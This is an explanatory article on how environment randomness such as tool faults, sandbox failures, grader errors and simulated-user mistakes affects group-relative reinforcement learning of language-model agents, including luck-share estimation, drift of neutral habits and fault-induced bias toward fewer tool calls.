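# Environment Randomness in Grouped Rollouts and What Policies Wrongly Learn from It

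## Grouped rollouts and the randomness hidden in them

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it attempt tasks, grading the attempts, and making the behavior that earned better grades more likely. The model is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training shifts those probabilities. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final reward. It is a single stretch of text when the model only answers questions, but when the model is an agent, which can call tools such as a search engine or a command line, the model's text alternates with the tools' output.

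Group-relative methods run the policy several times on the same prompt and score each rollout relative to the others. This comparison takes little compute, and it works well when the rollouts differ only in what the policy did. But an agent's rollouts can also differ because a tool was broken in one of them.

### From rewards to updates

The trainer wants to raise the expected reward, but it cannot differentiate through a website or a test suite. It can compute how a small change in the model's parameters θ would change the probability of the text that the model wrote. The gradient of a rollout's log-probability is its *score*:

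$$S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here τ is the rollout, $a_t$ is a token the model produced, and $s_t$ is everything before that token. A step in the direction of S makes this rollout more likely. By the policy-gradient theorem, the average of R·S, reward times score, over many rollouts approaches the gradient of the expected reward. So the trainer samples some rollouts, multiplies each score by its reward, and moves the parameters along the sum. This is the 1992 REINFORCE algorithm, which *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) revived for language models, treating a whole response as one action.

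If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, multiplying the score by the raw reward gives every success the same weight, whether the task was trivial or nearly hopeless. Trainers therefore subtract a *baseline*, the reward they expected on that prompt, and multiply the score by the difference, called the *advantage*. A positive advantage reinforces the rollout's actions and a negative one discourages them. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the average update, because scores average to zero. They do so because the probabilities of all possible rollouts add up to one, so they cannot all rise together.

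$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The argument needs a baseline that does not depend on the actions under evaluation.

The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the company DeepSeek, dropped that network because it was typically about as large as the policy and hard to train when the only reward arrives at the last token. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead samples G outputs for one question and uses their average reward as the baseline. These G rollouts of one prompt form a *group*, and DeepSeekMath used groups of 64. Agent rollouts take far more compute, and Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying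 Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained a travel-planning agent with groups of eight.

### Three ways to compute the advantage

Write $R_1, \dots, R_G$ for the rewards in a group. The *leave-one-out advantage* compares a rollout with the average of its siblings:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) uses this form, which Ahmadian and colleagues credit to Kool and others (2019). Because the baseline excludes a rollout's own reward, the gradient estimate is exactly unbiased, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

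The *mean-centered advantage* subtracts the mean $\bar R$ of the whole group, the rollout itself included:

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R$$

This equals the leave-one-out advantage times (G−1)/G, so for a group of eight the update shrinks by an eighth and keeps its direction. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a variant from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), uses this advantage.

GRPO itself goes one step further and divides by the standard deviation s of the group's rewards, which gives the *standardized advantage*:

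$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s + \epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) classify the leave-one-out version as unbiased, the mean-centered version as proportional to an unbiased estimate, and the standardized version as biased. Dividing by s also has its own effects when outcomes depend partly on chance. For a group of eight with six successes and two failures, s is 0.43 and the values are as follows.

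| Advantage | Method | Each success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | RLOO | +0.29 | −0.86 |
| Mean-centered | Dr. GRPO | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Standardized | GRPO | +0.58 | −1.73 |

In all three rows, the group's advantages add up to zero, so when one rollout loses its reward, for whatever reason, the advantage of every other rollout in the group rises. If all rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

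The trainer then applies each rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote in it. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) points out that a decisive reasoning step and filler therefore get identical credit. For agents, the advantage applies to the model's tokens in every turn, but not to the text that tools return. That text influences what the model writes next, but *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that it contributes "neither likelihood terms nor policy gradients". If a server crash makes the rollout lose its reward, the negative advantage falls on the tokens the model wrote before and after the crash, and none falls on the error message.

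### Two sources of chance

Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, separates the randomness of a rollout into two independent parts. One is the *schedule*, written ω: everything the environment draws at random, such as which tool calls fail and whether the grader makes a mistake. The other is *policy sampling*, written ξ: the randomness in the model's own choice of tokens. The reward depends on both,

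$$R = R(\omega, \xi),$$

and the advantage formulas take in R and nothing else. A rollout that failed because the model searched for the wrong customer and one that failed because the customer database was down both enter the group as a zero.

Setting the temperature to 0, where a model should always pick its most probable token, does not cleanly isolate the schedule. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests, and repeated each configuration ten times. The success rate of a single pass over the benchmark varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points within a configuration, and the variation persisted in the passes that used temperature 0. Part of the remaining variation comes from the environment, but part comes from the software that runs the model,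 where rounding and the batching of requests can tip a close choice between two tokens. This second part changes what the model writes, so it belongs with policy sampling. The runs also diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, so two rollouts of one prompt will often send different requests to their environment.

A mathematics problem with an exact answer checker has almost no environment randomness. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes text generation as a process with deterministic transitions, in which each new state is the old text plus the new token. Its reward is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the model's tokens fully determine the reward. Even a flaw in the checker would not add randomness, because a checker that misreads a certain way of writing a fraction misreads it every time. The policy can still learn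 from that error, perhaps wrongly.

Each tool call is another chance for conditions to differ between rollouts in the same group. Wu and colleagues started their travel-planning agents from successful demonstrations that averaged 9.2 tool calls. If each of nine calls fails independently with probability 0.05, the chance that a rollout meets at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. In a group of eight, about three rollouts would then meet a failure and the other five would not. Sakib's experiments used a much harsher simulator, with a fault rate of 25% per eligible call, and about three quarters of the episodes met a fault. An agent can often retry after a fault and still earn the reward.

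### Where the environment's draws come from

Tool and network faults are the most familiar source. Sakib's simulator, a fictional back office with customers, orders and support tickets, includes errors that vanish on a retry, rate limits that block calls until a waiting time has passed, outages that last for the rest of the episode, and lists that arrive cut short. Such faults are common on the live web. *PatchScout* (2026), a web data collection system, made 344,588 attempts to fetch a page, and roughly 19% failed. Not all of these failures would count as luck in a training group. About a third were "not found" errors, and a page that no longer exists is missing for every rollout that requests it. Nearly half were refusals by the server, which may depend on how many requests it has just received. Group training adds to this load. *DeepResearcher* (2025), which used GRPO to train a research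 agent on the real web, mentions bursts of 4,096 search and crawling operations, and websites that answered crawlers with irrelevant content or not at all.

Coding agents run commands and edit files inside sandboxes, which are containers isolated to prevent harm elsewhere, and these sandboxes can fail. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of early rollouts, roughly 16% of which contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the model. Container images had filled the disks, and the resulting slowness caused timeouts that invalidated 6–7% of all rollouts. In the worst cases, one fault left the agent with empty observations for about the next forty steps. That team trains with PPO, but sandbox faults do not depend on the learning algorithm, so a GRPO group on the same machines would have had them too.

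A stale read is harder to notice because the tool reports no error. In Sakib's simulator, a read can return a snapshot from before the agent's last change. An agent that has just corrected a shipping address may look up the order, see the old address and conclude that its correction failed. In a sibling rollout with the same correction but a fresh read, the agent would continue with the task.

With live search, two rollouts can send the same query minutes apart and read different pages. *SearchArt* (2026), a project that trains search agents with production web services, lists changing page content, interference from advertisements, delays and failed requests.

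Rollouts in the same group can start from different states. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) trains a visual agent with GRPO on live websites, where each rollout has its own browser and its own timing. The paper reports page updates, pop-ups, redirects and bot detection among the disturbances. The prompt fixes the start address, but one rollout may load a product page there and another a cookie banner.

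Conversational agents are usually trained with a second language model playing the user. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built such environments for GRPO, with fixed rules governing the task and a model generating the user's replies. These simulated users make mistakes. In one conversation from *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), the simulated user said a picture message had gone through, although the last relevant check had reported a failure. Jain and Sandhu kept one agent unchanged over 375 customer-service tasks and swapped only the model that played the user, and the agent's mean reward ranged from 0.644 to 0.796. That 15-point spread compares different simulators, but a training group normally uses one, so the more relevant figure is how often that simulator errs in some rollouts and not in others. When the user departed from its assigned goal, the agent's pass rate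 was 51.5 percentage points lower on average, but Jain and Sandhu counted only 134 such failures in 2,618 scored conversations. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark of the same family, annotators read 194 conversations and found four with a user error serious enough to make a correct agent fail. A well-built simulator may thus make serious errors in only a few percent of conversations, but each one greatly reduces the agent's chance of passing.

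Graders also make errors, which directly change the reward. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) train coding agents with GRPO. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch, applies the patch in a separate sandbox and runs the tests there. Of 500 reference patches, the benchmark's own solutions, 15 received different verdicts under different execution conditions, 11 of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. These differences add randomness within a group only if conditions change between grading runs, so the 3% is not a rate of random flips. The KAT-Coder team found a larger problem in its own system, where setting up remote sandboxes could overwrite settings that the graders relied on. This corrupted the results on 6–7% of samples and in effect flipped their rewards. If such flips were independent across rollouts, about four in ten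 groups of eight would contain at least one.

### Mild and harsh conditions

Suppose there are only two kinds of schedule, mild and harsh, and an agent attempts one task many times, earning 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each rollout has an independent 50% chance of getting either kind. Under a mild schedule, the tools mostly work and the agent succeeds with probability 0.9. Under a harsh schedule, the tools it needs keep failing, and the same agent with the same parameters succeeds with probability 0.3. The trainer receives the rewards but no record of which kind of schedule each rollout got.

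## How luck enters the comparison between rollouts

Over many attempts this agent succeeds 60% of the time, halfway between its success rates of 0.9 under mild conditions and 0.3 under harsh ones. If a group contains one rollout under each condition, the probability that only the mild one succeeds is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability that only the harsh one succeeds is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. So when their rewards differ, the successful rollout is the one whose tools worked about 95% of the time. The trainer will reinforce the text of the successful rollout and discourage the text of the failed one, even though the same policy produced both.

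### Splitting the variance of the reward

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, gives a way to say how much of the difference between rollouts comes from the environment. Write μ for the mean reward on the prompt and m(ω) for the mean reward under one particular schedule ω. Any reward's distance from μ has two parts:

$$R - \mu = \big(R - m(\omega)\big) + \big(m(\omega) - \mu\big)$$

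Now square both sides and average. The cross term disappears, because under any fixed schedule R − m(ω) averages to zero, and what remains is the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\omega\big(m(\omega)\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{env}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid \omega)\big]}_{\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}$$

The first term measures how much the average reward varies between schedules. The second measures how much rewards vary among rollouts with the same schedule. Sakib calls the first term's share of the total the *luck share*, λ = σ²_env / (σ²_env + σ²_pol).

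In the running example, both conditional success rates are 0.3 away from the mean of 0.6, so σ²_env is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 within the mild schedules and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 within the harsh ones, averaging 0.15. The two parts add up to 0.24, the variance of any 0-or-1 reward with mean 0.6, and the luck share is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. Rewards within a group of eight vary slightly less on average, because their variance is measured around the group's own mean. *RC-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training agents that call tools over several turns, proves that the variance inside a group averages (G−1)/G of the total. Here that is 0.21, and the schedules still account for 37.5% of it.

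The other 62.5%, σ²_pol, contains everything that the schedule alone does not explain, so it includes both skill and the interaction between the policy's choices and the faults. Suppose one could replay each rollout's token-sampling randomness under the other kind of schedule, and that 30% of these samples succeed under both kinds, 60% only under mild conditions and 10% under neither. These proportions fit the success rates of 0.9 and 0.3. Averaged over the two conditions, the three types of sample earn rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the variance of these averages is 0.09. The remaining 0.06 of the 0.15 in σ²_pol is interaction. It comes from samples such as a plan that gives up after one failed call, which does no harm when the tools work but makes the rollout fail when they don't. Other proportions would fit the same two success rates but divide the 0.15 differently, so one can't infer the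 size of the interaction from the luck share.

The 0.09 that comes from policy sampling alone is also a kind of chance, since one set of parameters produced all the samples. But training can use it, because the better samples contain different tokens from the worse ones.

### Estimating the luck share

The trainer's ordinary logs don't separate the two parts, because each schedule occurs in only one rollout. To separate them, Sakib freezes the policy, draws K schedules for a task and runs M rollouts under each, with fresh policy sampling every time. The rewards fill a table with K rows and M columns. If the row averages differ a lot, the schedule affects the reward.

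The row averages would differ somewhat even if the schedule had no effect, since each comes from only M samples. The estimator subtracts this expected scatter:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{env}} = \max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\bar R_k - \bar R)^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2_{\text{pol}}}{M}\Big), \qquad \hat\sigma^2_{\text{pol}} = \frac{1}{K(M-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(R_{km} - \bar R_k)^2$$

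In an invented 8×8 table from the running example, the four mild rows contain 7, 7, 8 and 7 successes and the four harsh rows contain 2, 3, 2 and 2. The row averages have a variance of 0.115, and the variance within rows is 0.161. Subtracting 0.161/8 = 0.020 from 0.115 gives an estimate of 0.095 for σ²_env, so the estimated luck share is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.161) = 0.37.

A single table gives only a rough estimate of λ, because eight fair draws will split six to two, or more unevenly, between mild and harsh schedules 29% of the time. Sakib therefore averages λ over 16 tasks, leaving out those where it is undefined because every rollout earned the same reward. Taking the maximum with zero also biases λ upward. When the schedule has no effect, the difference is negative about as often as it is positive, and replacing the negative values with zero leaves an average luck share of about 0.03 for 8×8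 tables. Sakib reports this bias without correcting for it, and it is small compared with the 0.33 to 0.38 that the untrained agent showed under tool faults.

The diagnostic requires 1,024 rollouts per checkpoint and an environment that can replay a schedule, so it can't be run on the live web. Its result applies only to the policy and tasks measured. The luck share is a ratio that statisticians call an intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses an intraclass correlation to measure how consistent agents are across repeated trials. In that paper, the classes are questions, and the variance within a class combines the effects of token sampling, tool errors and rate limits. For the luck share, the question is fixed and the classes are schedules.

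### Why the average update is still right

A luck share of 0.375 doesn't mean that training moves in the wrong direction. With leave-one-out advantages the luck cancels on average, even when every rollout has its own schedule. The objective is the expected reward over both sources of chance, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\omega,\xi}[R]$, and the gradient estimate from one group is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}(R_i - b_i)\,S_i$$

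where $b_i$ is the average reward of rollout i's siblings.

The proof, which follows Sakib's, starts with a single rollout. Once the schedule is fixed, the tools' output depends only on what the model has written so far. The probability of a sequence of tokens a is then the product of the policy's own token probabilities, and

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\omega p(\omega) \sum_a R(\omega, a) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

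Only the product depends on θ. Its gradient is the product times the score S, so ∇J = E[R·S]. Reward times score therefore equals the gradient on average, even with the faults included.

Next comes the baseline. Hold rollout i's schedule fixed, together with everything about its siblings. The score $S_i$ still averages to zero, as scores always do under the policy's own sampling, whatever error messages or stale records the tools return. The baseline $b_i$ comes entirely from the siblings, so here it is a constant, and a constant times something that averages to zero also averages to zero. Hence E[b_i·S_i] = 0. Putting the two results together gives

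$$\mathbb{E}[g] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(\mathbb{E}[R_i S_i] - \mathbb{E}[b_i S_i]\big) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

No step required the sibling rollouts to meet the same conditions. The result also holds for the mean-centered advantage, which differs only by a constant factor.

The argument does need several assumptions. Neither the probabilities of the schedules nor the reward function may depend directly on the policy's parameters. A policy that grades its own work violates this, because each update also changes the grader. An agent that meets more faults because it makes more calls does not, since the calls are actions and the score covers them, although the next section shows what such an agent learns. Sampling must also be on-policy, so that the model that wrote the tokens is the one whose probabilities the trainer differentiates. Trainers depart from this when they take several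 steps on one batch, or when their generation software computes slightly different probabilities from their training software. The siblings' token sampling must be independent once their schedules are given. Finally, the advantage must not include division by the group's standard deviation, which contains $R_i$ and so is not a constant when rollout i varies. Standard GRPO therefore falls outside the proof. (Sakib adds technical conditions on finite variances and on exchanging derivatives with averages, which cause little trouble for bounded rewards and texts of limited length.)

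The "right" gradient is the gradient of J, the expected reward in the noisy environment. In the running example, J is the average of the success rates under mild and harsh conditions. Suppose a change in behavior raises the harsh rate from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers the mild rate from 0.9 to 0.85. J rises from 0.6 to 0.625, so training favors the change, even though it makes the agent worse at the task when its tools work. For a developer who cares mainly about performance with working tools, J is the wrong objective, even if its gradient is accurate.

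Grading errors are often less harmful. If a grader rejects every correct solution with probability δ_FN and accepts every wrong one with probability δ_FP, the expected reward is δ_FP + (1 − δ_FN − δ_FP) × P(correct). As long as the factor 1 − δ_FN − δ_FP is positive, the gradient is shorter but points the same way. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for GRPO in a simplified model with very large groups, where noise slows learning without changing where it ends. The paper also reports training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial grading errors, where validation accuracy rose when the factor was positive and fell when it was negative. All this assumes that error rates are the same for every correct solution, since a grader that rejects one correct coding style more often than another rewards the policy for avoiding that style.

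### What one group can teach

A single group can be far from the average. Suppose the agent has a useless habit, such as listing all open tickets before it starts, and that the success rate is 0.6 with or without it. In one group of eight, four rollouts happen to contain the habit and four do not. If a rollouts with the habit succeed and b without it, the mean-centered advantages of the four habit rollouts add up to (a − b)/2. The habit gets no net push only if a equals b, and the probability of that is

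$$P(a=b) = \sum_{k=0}^{4}\left[\binom{4}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{4-k}\right]^2 \approx 0.28$$

In the other 72% of groups, the habit gets credit half the time and blame half the time. In 28% of all groups, the two sides differ by at least two successes out of four, which would look like strong evidence to anyone who saw only one such group.

Policy sampling alone makes some rollouts fail, so the habit would still receive credit or blame in 48% of groups if all eight rollouts met mild conditions, and in 70% if all eight met harsh ones. Any small group has this problem, and differences in schedule add to it.

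In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) illustrate this distinction with a small decision problem. On one branch the last action determines the reward, and on the other the reward is a coin flip regardless of the last action. They argue that an action with no effect on the reward, like the last one on the second branch, should get zero credit. Its exact advantage, computed from true expected rewards, is zero, but a group of eight rollouts gives only a noisy estimate of that advantage.

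Assigning credit to a whole rollout can also reinforce mistakes that the agent later fixed. *CLEANER* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026) describes rollouts in which the model writes faulty code, reads the error, fixes the code and succeeds. The faulty call and the fix then receive the same positive advantage. The model causes these errors, not the environment, but the advantage is calculated in the same way. Training reinforces the faulty call within that rollout, but the average effect over many groups depends on whether rollouts that contain such a call succeed more or less often than the others.

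### How a neutral habit can drift

Updates that average zero still add up to a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose the useless habit has its own parameter, the log-odds that a rollout contains it, and the probability starts at 50%. With mean-centered advantages, one group of eight changes the parameter by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation √(7 × 0.24 × 0.25)/8 = 0.081, times the learning rate. For a useful habit that raises success by two percentage points, the average change per group is 7/8 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0044, also times the learning rate.

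After n groups, the useful habit has risen by about 0.0044·n, while a useless one has typically drifted 0.081·√n in either direction. The two distances are equal at about 340 groups. If the learning rate makes that distance 1.5 in log-odds, the useful habit has risen from 50% to 82% on average, and a useless one could easily be at 82% or 18%. Without the 0.09 of variance that comes from the schedules, the two distances would be equal at about 215 groups. Averaging many groups in each update makes the steps smaller, but the comparison still depends on the total number of groups.

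Luck averages out better for behavior that affects the reward. If chance makes a harmful habit common, the agent loses reward and later updates reduce the habit. A useless habit doesn't affect the reward, so there is no such correction. Once nearly every rollout contains the habit, or nearly none does, few groups include rollouts both with and without it to compare, so it changes very slowly. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves a general version of this for reasoning text. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the text before the answer can move arbitrarily far from human language without lowering the expected reward. The theorem shows that this drift is possible but doesn't predict that it will happen.

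Population geneticists call this process genetic drift. Variants with no effect on survival spread or vanish by chance, and do so faster in small populations. Rad and colleagues apply the same mathematics to GRPO, with random fluctuations that shrink as 1/√G. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) simulated GRPO with twelve possible solutions, eight of them correct. In their model, GRPO has no systematic preference among correct solutions, but sampling noise changes their shares. With 16 samples per update, a single solution came to dominate after a median of about 4,700 updates. With 64 samples, this had not happened when the simulation ended at update 5,000.

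Other models contain a force in addition to drift. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) ran GRPO on a toy problem with three equally correct tokens. From a uniform start, chance in sampling made one token slightly more common, and training then systematically increased its lead until it took over, while the total probability of a correct answer stayed high. When each option has its own parameter and wrong options are still being sampled, the more common of two correct options gets the larger average push. This force disappears if every option has the same success rate, as in the example of the useless habit, leaving only drift.

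Experiments with real language models show that policies change when rewards are pure luck, though not in a clean random walk. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO, giving each rollout a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever it contained, so the luck share was 1. The policies changed even though the advantages averaged zero. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, trained on hard competition problems, its validation accuracy followed a path that, in the paper's words, "resembles a random walk". On easier problems, accuracy often improved.

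Under random rewards, part of the policy's change was in a consistent direction, which the rewards cannot have caused. GRPO normally uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once the change in one update exceeds a limit. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found falling entropy under random rewards with symmetric clipping, in base models from three families. So in practice, the updates caused by luck need not average exactly zero. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards sometimes improve accuracy. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists clipping, test problems already present in the model's training data, and the strength of the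 starting model as competing explanations.

None of these experiments followed a useless habit through the training of a tool-using agent. The claim that environment luck spreads such habits in practice is therefore inferred from the arithmetic, the toy simulations and the coin-flip runs. A penalty for moving away from the starting model should limit the effect. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that with such a penalty, REINFORCE training on a simple choice problem ends with the equally good options in their original proportions. Sakib's training runs used no such penalty.

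### Correct groups that look mixed

Grading errors can create a comparison where none should exist. Suppose the grader rejects a correct result with probability q, independently for each rollout, and never accepts a wrong one. If all G rollouts in a group are correct, an exact grader gives them equal rewards and every advantage is zero. With the faulty grader, the rewards are equal only if it rejects none of the rollouts, with probability (1−q)^G, or all of them, with probability q^G. The chance that an all-correct group looks mixed is therefore

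$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - (1-q)^G - q^G$$

| Error rate q | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.81 | >0.99 |

Larger groups give better averages, but they are also more likely to contain at least one error.

With q = 0.10 and eight rollouts, the most common mixed outcome is a single rejection, which occurs in 38% of all-correct groups. The rejected rollout's reward is 0.875 below the group mean, and each sibling's is 0.125 above it. Sakib's trainer divides these differences by the sample standard deviation, √0.125 ≈ 0.354, so the rejected rollout gets an advantage of −2.47 and each sibling gets +0.35. The update therefore strongly discourages a correct solution because of one grading error. (The earlier table of advantages uses the population formula, which would give −2.65 and +0.38 here.)

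The error is equally likely to hit any of the eight, so over all-correct groups these pushes average zero and add only noise. The amount of noise grows as the agent improves. At a true success rate of 0.6, fewer than 2% of groups of eight are all correct. At 0.95 about 66% are, and 38% of all groups then contain no differences except grading errors. For this kind of grader and a true success rate p, the variance between schedules is p²q(1−q), and dividing by the total variance of the observed reward gives

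$$\lambda = \frac{pq}{1 - (1-q)\,p}$$

With q = 0.10, the luck share is 0.13 at p = 0.6 and 0.66 at p = 0.95. It is 1 for an agent that always solves the task, so any remaining differences between its scores on that prompt are grading errors.

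## When the chance of failure depends on what the agent does

A useless habit gets credit and blame by chance, and the two balance out over many groups. They stop balancing when the environment fails more often for one behavior than for another. For example, a tool can fail only when the agent calls it, so an agent that makes more calls encounters more failures.

Suppose each tool call fails with probability 0.02, and a single failure ruins the rollout. The policy has two strategies. The thorough one makes 20 calls and would succeed 80% of the time if the tools always worked. The hasty one makes 5 calls and would succeed 70% of the time. To succeed in the faulty environment, a rollout must also get through all its calls without a fault:

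$$\text{thorough: } 0.8 \times 0.98^{20} \approx 0.53 \qquad\qquad \text{hasty: } 0.7 \times 0.98^{5} \approx 0.63$$

At a fault rate of 2% per call, a third of the thorough rollouts hit a fault, compared with a tenth of the hasty ones. The hasty strategy therefore succeeds more often, although it would succeed less often without faults. Each extra call multiplies the chance of success by 0.98, so the faults penalize extra calls even though no developer chose to do so. The hasty strategy does better at any fault rate above about 0.9% per call.

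Let p be the probability that the policy picks the thorough strategy, and let φ be the log-odds of p. The expected reward is J = 0.534p + 0.633(1 − p), and its slope is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\varphi} = p(1-p)(0.534 - 0.633)$$

At p = 0.5 the slope is −0.025. With reliable tools, the difference in brackets would be 0.8 − 0.7, and the slope would be +0.025. The faults reverse the direction of the push but leave it about as strong.

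More data, whether from larger groups or bigger batches, makes the agent more reliably hasty instead of correcting the problem. With groups of eight, the average push towards haste exceeds the random drift after about 14 groups, compared with 340 for the habit that raised success by two percentage points.

### The right gradient for the wrong environment

Leave-one-out advantages still give the exact gradient of J on average, and the hasty strategy maximizes J. Training has therefore found the better strategy if the deployed agent will face the same 2% fault rate. But if the deployed tools are reliable, the hasty agent succeeds 70% of the time when it could have succeeded 80%.

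The example also assumes that the agent can't recover from a failed call. If a retry fails independently of the first attempt, allowing one retry lowers the chance of losing a call from 2% to 0.04%.

| Strategy | Calls | No faults | 2% faults | 2% faults, one retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 20 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Hasty | 5 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

A thorough agent that retries after faults does almost as well as it would without them, unless an outage lasts for the rest of the rollout, when retrying doesn't help. Training can reinforce this behavior only if the policy sometimes samples it, and an agent that becomes hasty early in training may rarely produce the long rollouts in which retries help most.

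Training with faults can help when the test also has faults. In Sakib's simulator, agents trained without faults succeeded in 56.4% of test episodes with faults, while agents trained with a separate fault schedule for each rollout succeeded in 61.8%. The comparison is rough because it uses only two training runs for one condition and three for the other.

Wu and colleagues tested the opposite mismatch. They trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter travel-planning agent with 0 to 10% of tool calls returning a message that the tool was unavailable, then tested every version without these faults. Success changed little up to a 5% fault rate but fell clearly at 10%, where a rollout with nine calls meets at least one fault 61% of the time. They attribute the drop to faults leaving too few successful rollouts to learn from. Learning to make fewer calls would also lower the score on a fault-free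 test. Success rates alone can't separate the two explanations, but counting each version's calls would help.

### Why sharing a schedule leaves the bias in place

One way to try to remove the bias is to give all rollouts in a group the same faults. In these *paired rollouts*, a call that fails for one rollout also fails for any other rollout in the group that makes the same call. Suppose the hasty strategy makes five calls and the thorough strategy starts with the same five. A group can then have one of three outcomes.

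- With probability 0.668, none of the 20 calls fails, and the thorough strategy leads by 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.
- With probability 0.236, the first five calls work but a later one fails. The thorough strategy always fails and the hasty one leads by 0.7.
- With probability 0.096, one of the first five calls fails and both strategies score zero.

The average difference is 0.668 × 0.1 − 0.236 × 0.7 = −0.099, the same as with independent faults. Two thirds of the groups now favor thoroughness, but the groups that favor haste do so seven times as strongly. The average stays the same because pairing changes which rollouts fail together without changing how often each one fails. A thorough rollout still makes 20 calls that each fail with probability 0.02. Sakib proves more generally that the expected leave-one-out gradient is identical with shared and separate schedules.

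### False zeros in a large training run

A rollout can encounter more faults by running longer, as well as by making more tool calls. If the sandbox failures described in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* occurred at a steady rate, a rollout that ran twice as long would have encountered about twice as many.

*Avalon-M1*, by Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), describes many failures of this kind. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, with up to nine copies of the model working together on each task. During training, they audited the environments every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. They searched the records for lost sessions, impossible rewards and suspicious clusters of identical scores, and checked each finding against the raw logs. The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

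The appendix on these audits distinguishes sessions that crash from sessions that end with a wrong grade. The trainer can retry or drop a crashed session, but if the environment wrongly returns a zero, the trainer treats it as a real failure. According to the appendix, such false zeros "correlate with behaviour, so they bias learning rather than merely adding noise". The table lists some of the problems fixed. Its last column is an inference from the symptoms, not a finding of the audit.

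| Problem | Environments fixed | Behavior it could penalize |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limits, server stalls or large transfers kill the session | 49 | Heavy computation, large files |
| An input that the grader cannot score ends the episode | 24 | Early or malformed submissions |
| Agents collide over shared files, counters or graders | 24 | Parallel work |
| Checks block honest builds, or an output cap hides results | 23 | Unusual builds, long output |
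| A language-model grader times out, returns no verdict or gets too long an input | 11 | Long answers |

The categories overlap, and the numbers count repositories with at least one fix, so they don't measure how often false zeros occur. Another 34 environments had misgrading or broken tasks, such as wrong reference answers or tasks that no agent could pass. An impossible task gives every rollout the same zero, so the policy learns nothing from it.

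Grading errors can do more harm when they depend on what the agent does, even if there are fewer of them. Suppose long answers are correct 80% of the time and short ones 75%. If a grader wrongly gives zero to one in ten correct answers of any length, the observed success rates are 72% and 67.5%, and training still favors long answers. If it makes this error only with long answers, the rates are 72% and 75%, and training shortens the answers, even though short answers are correct less often.

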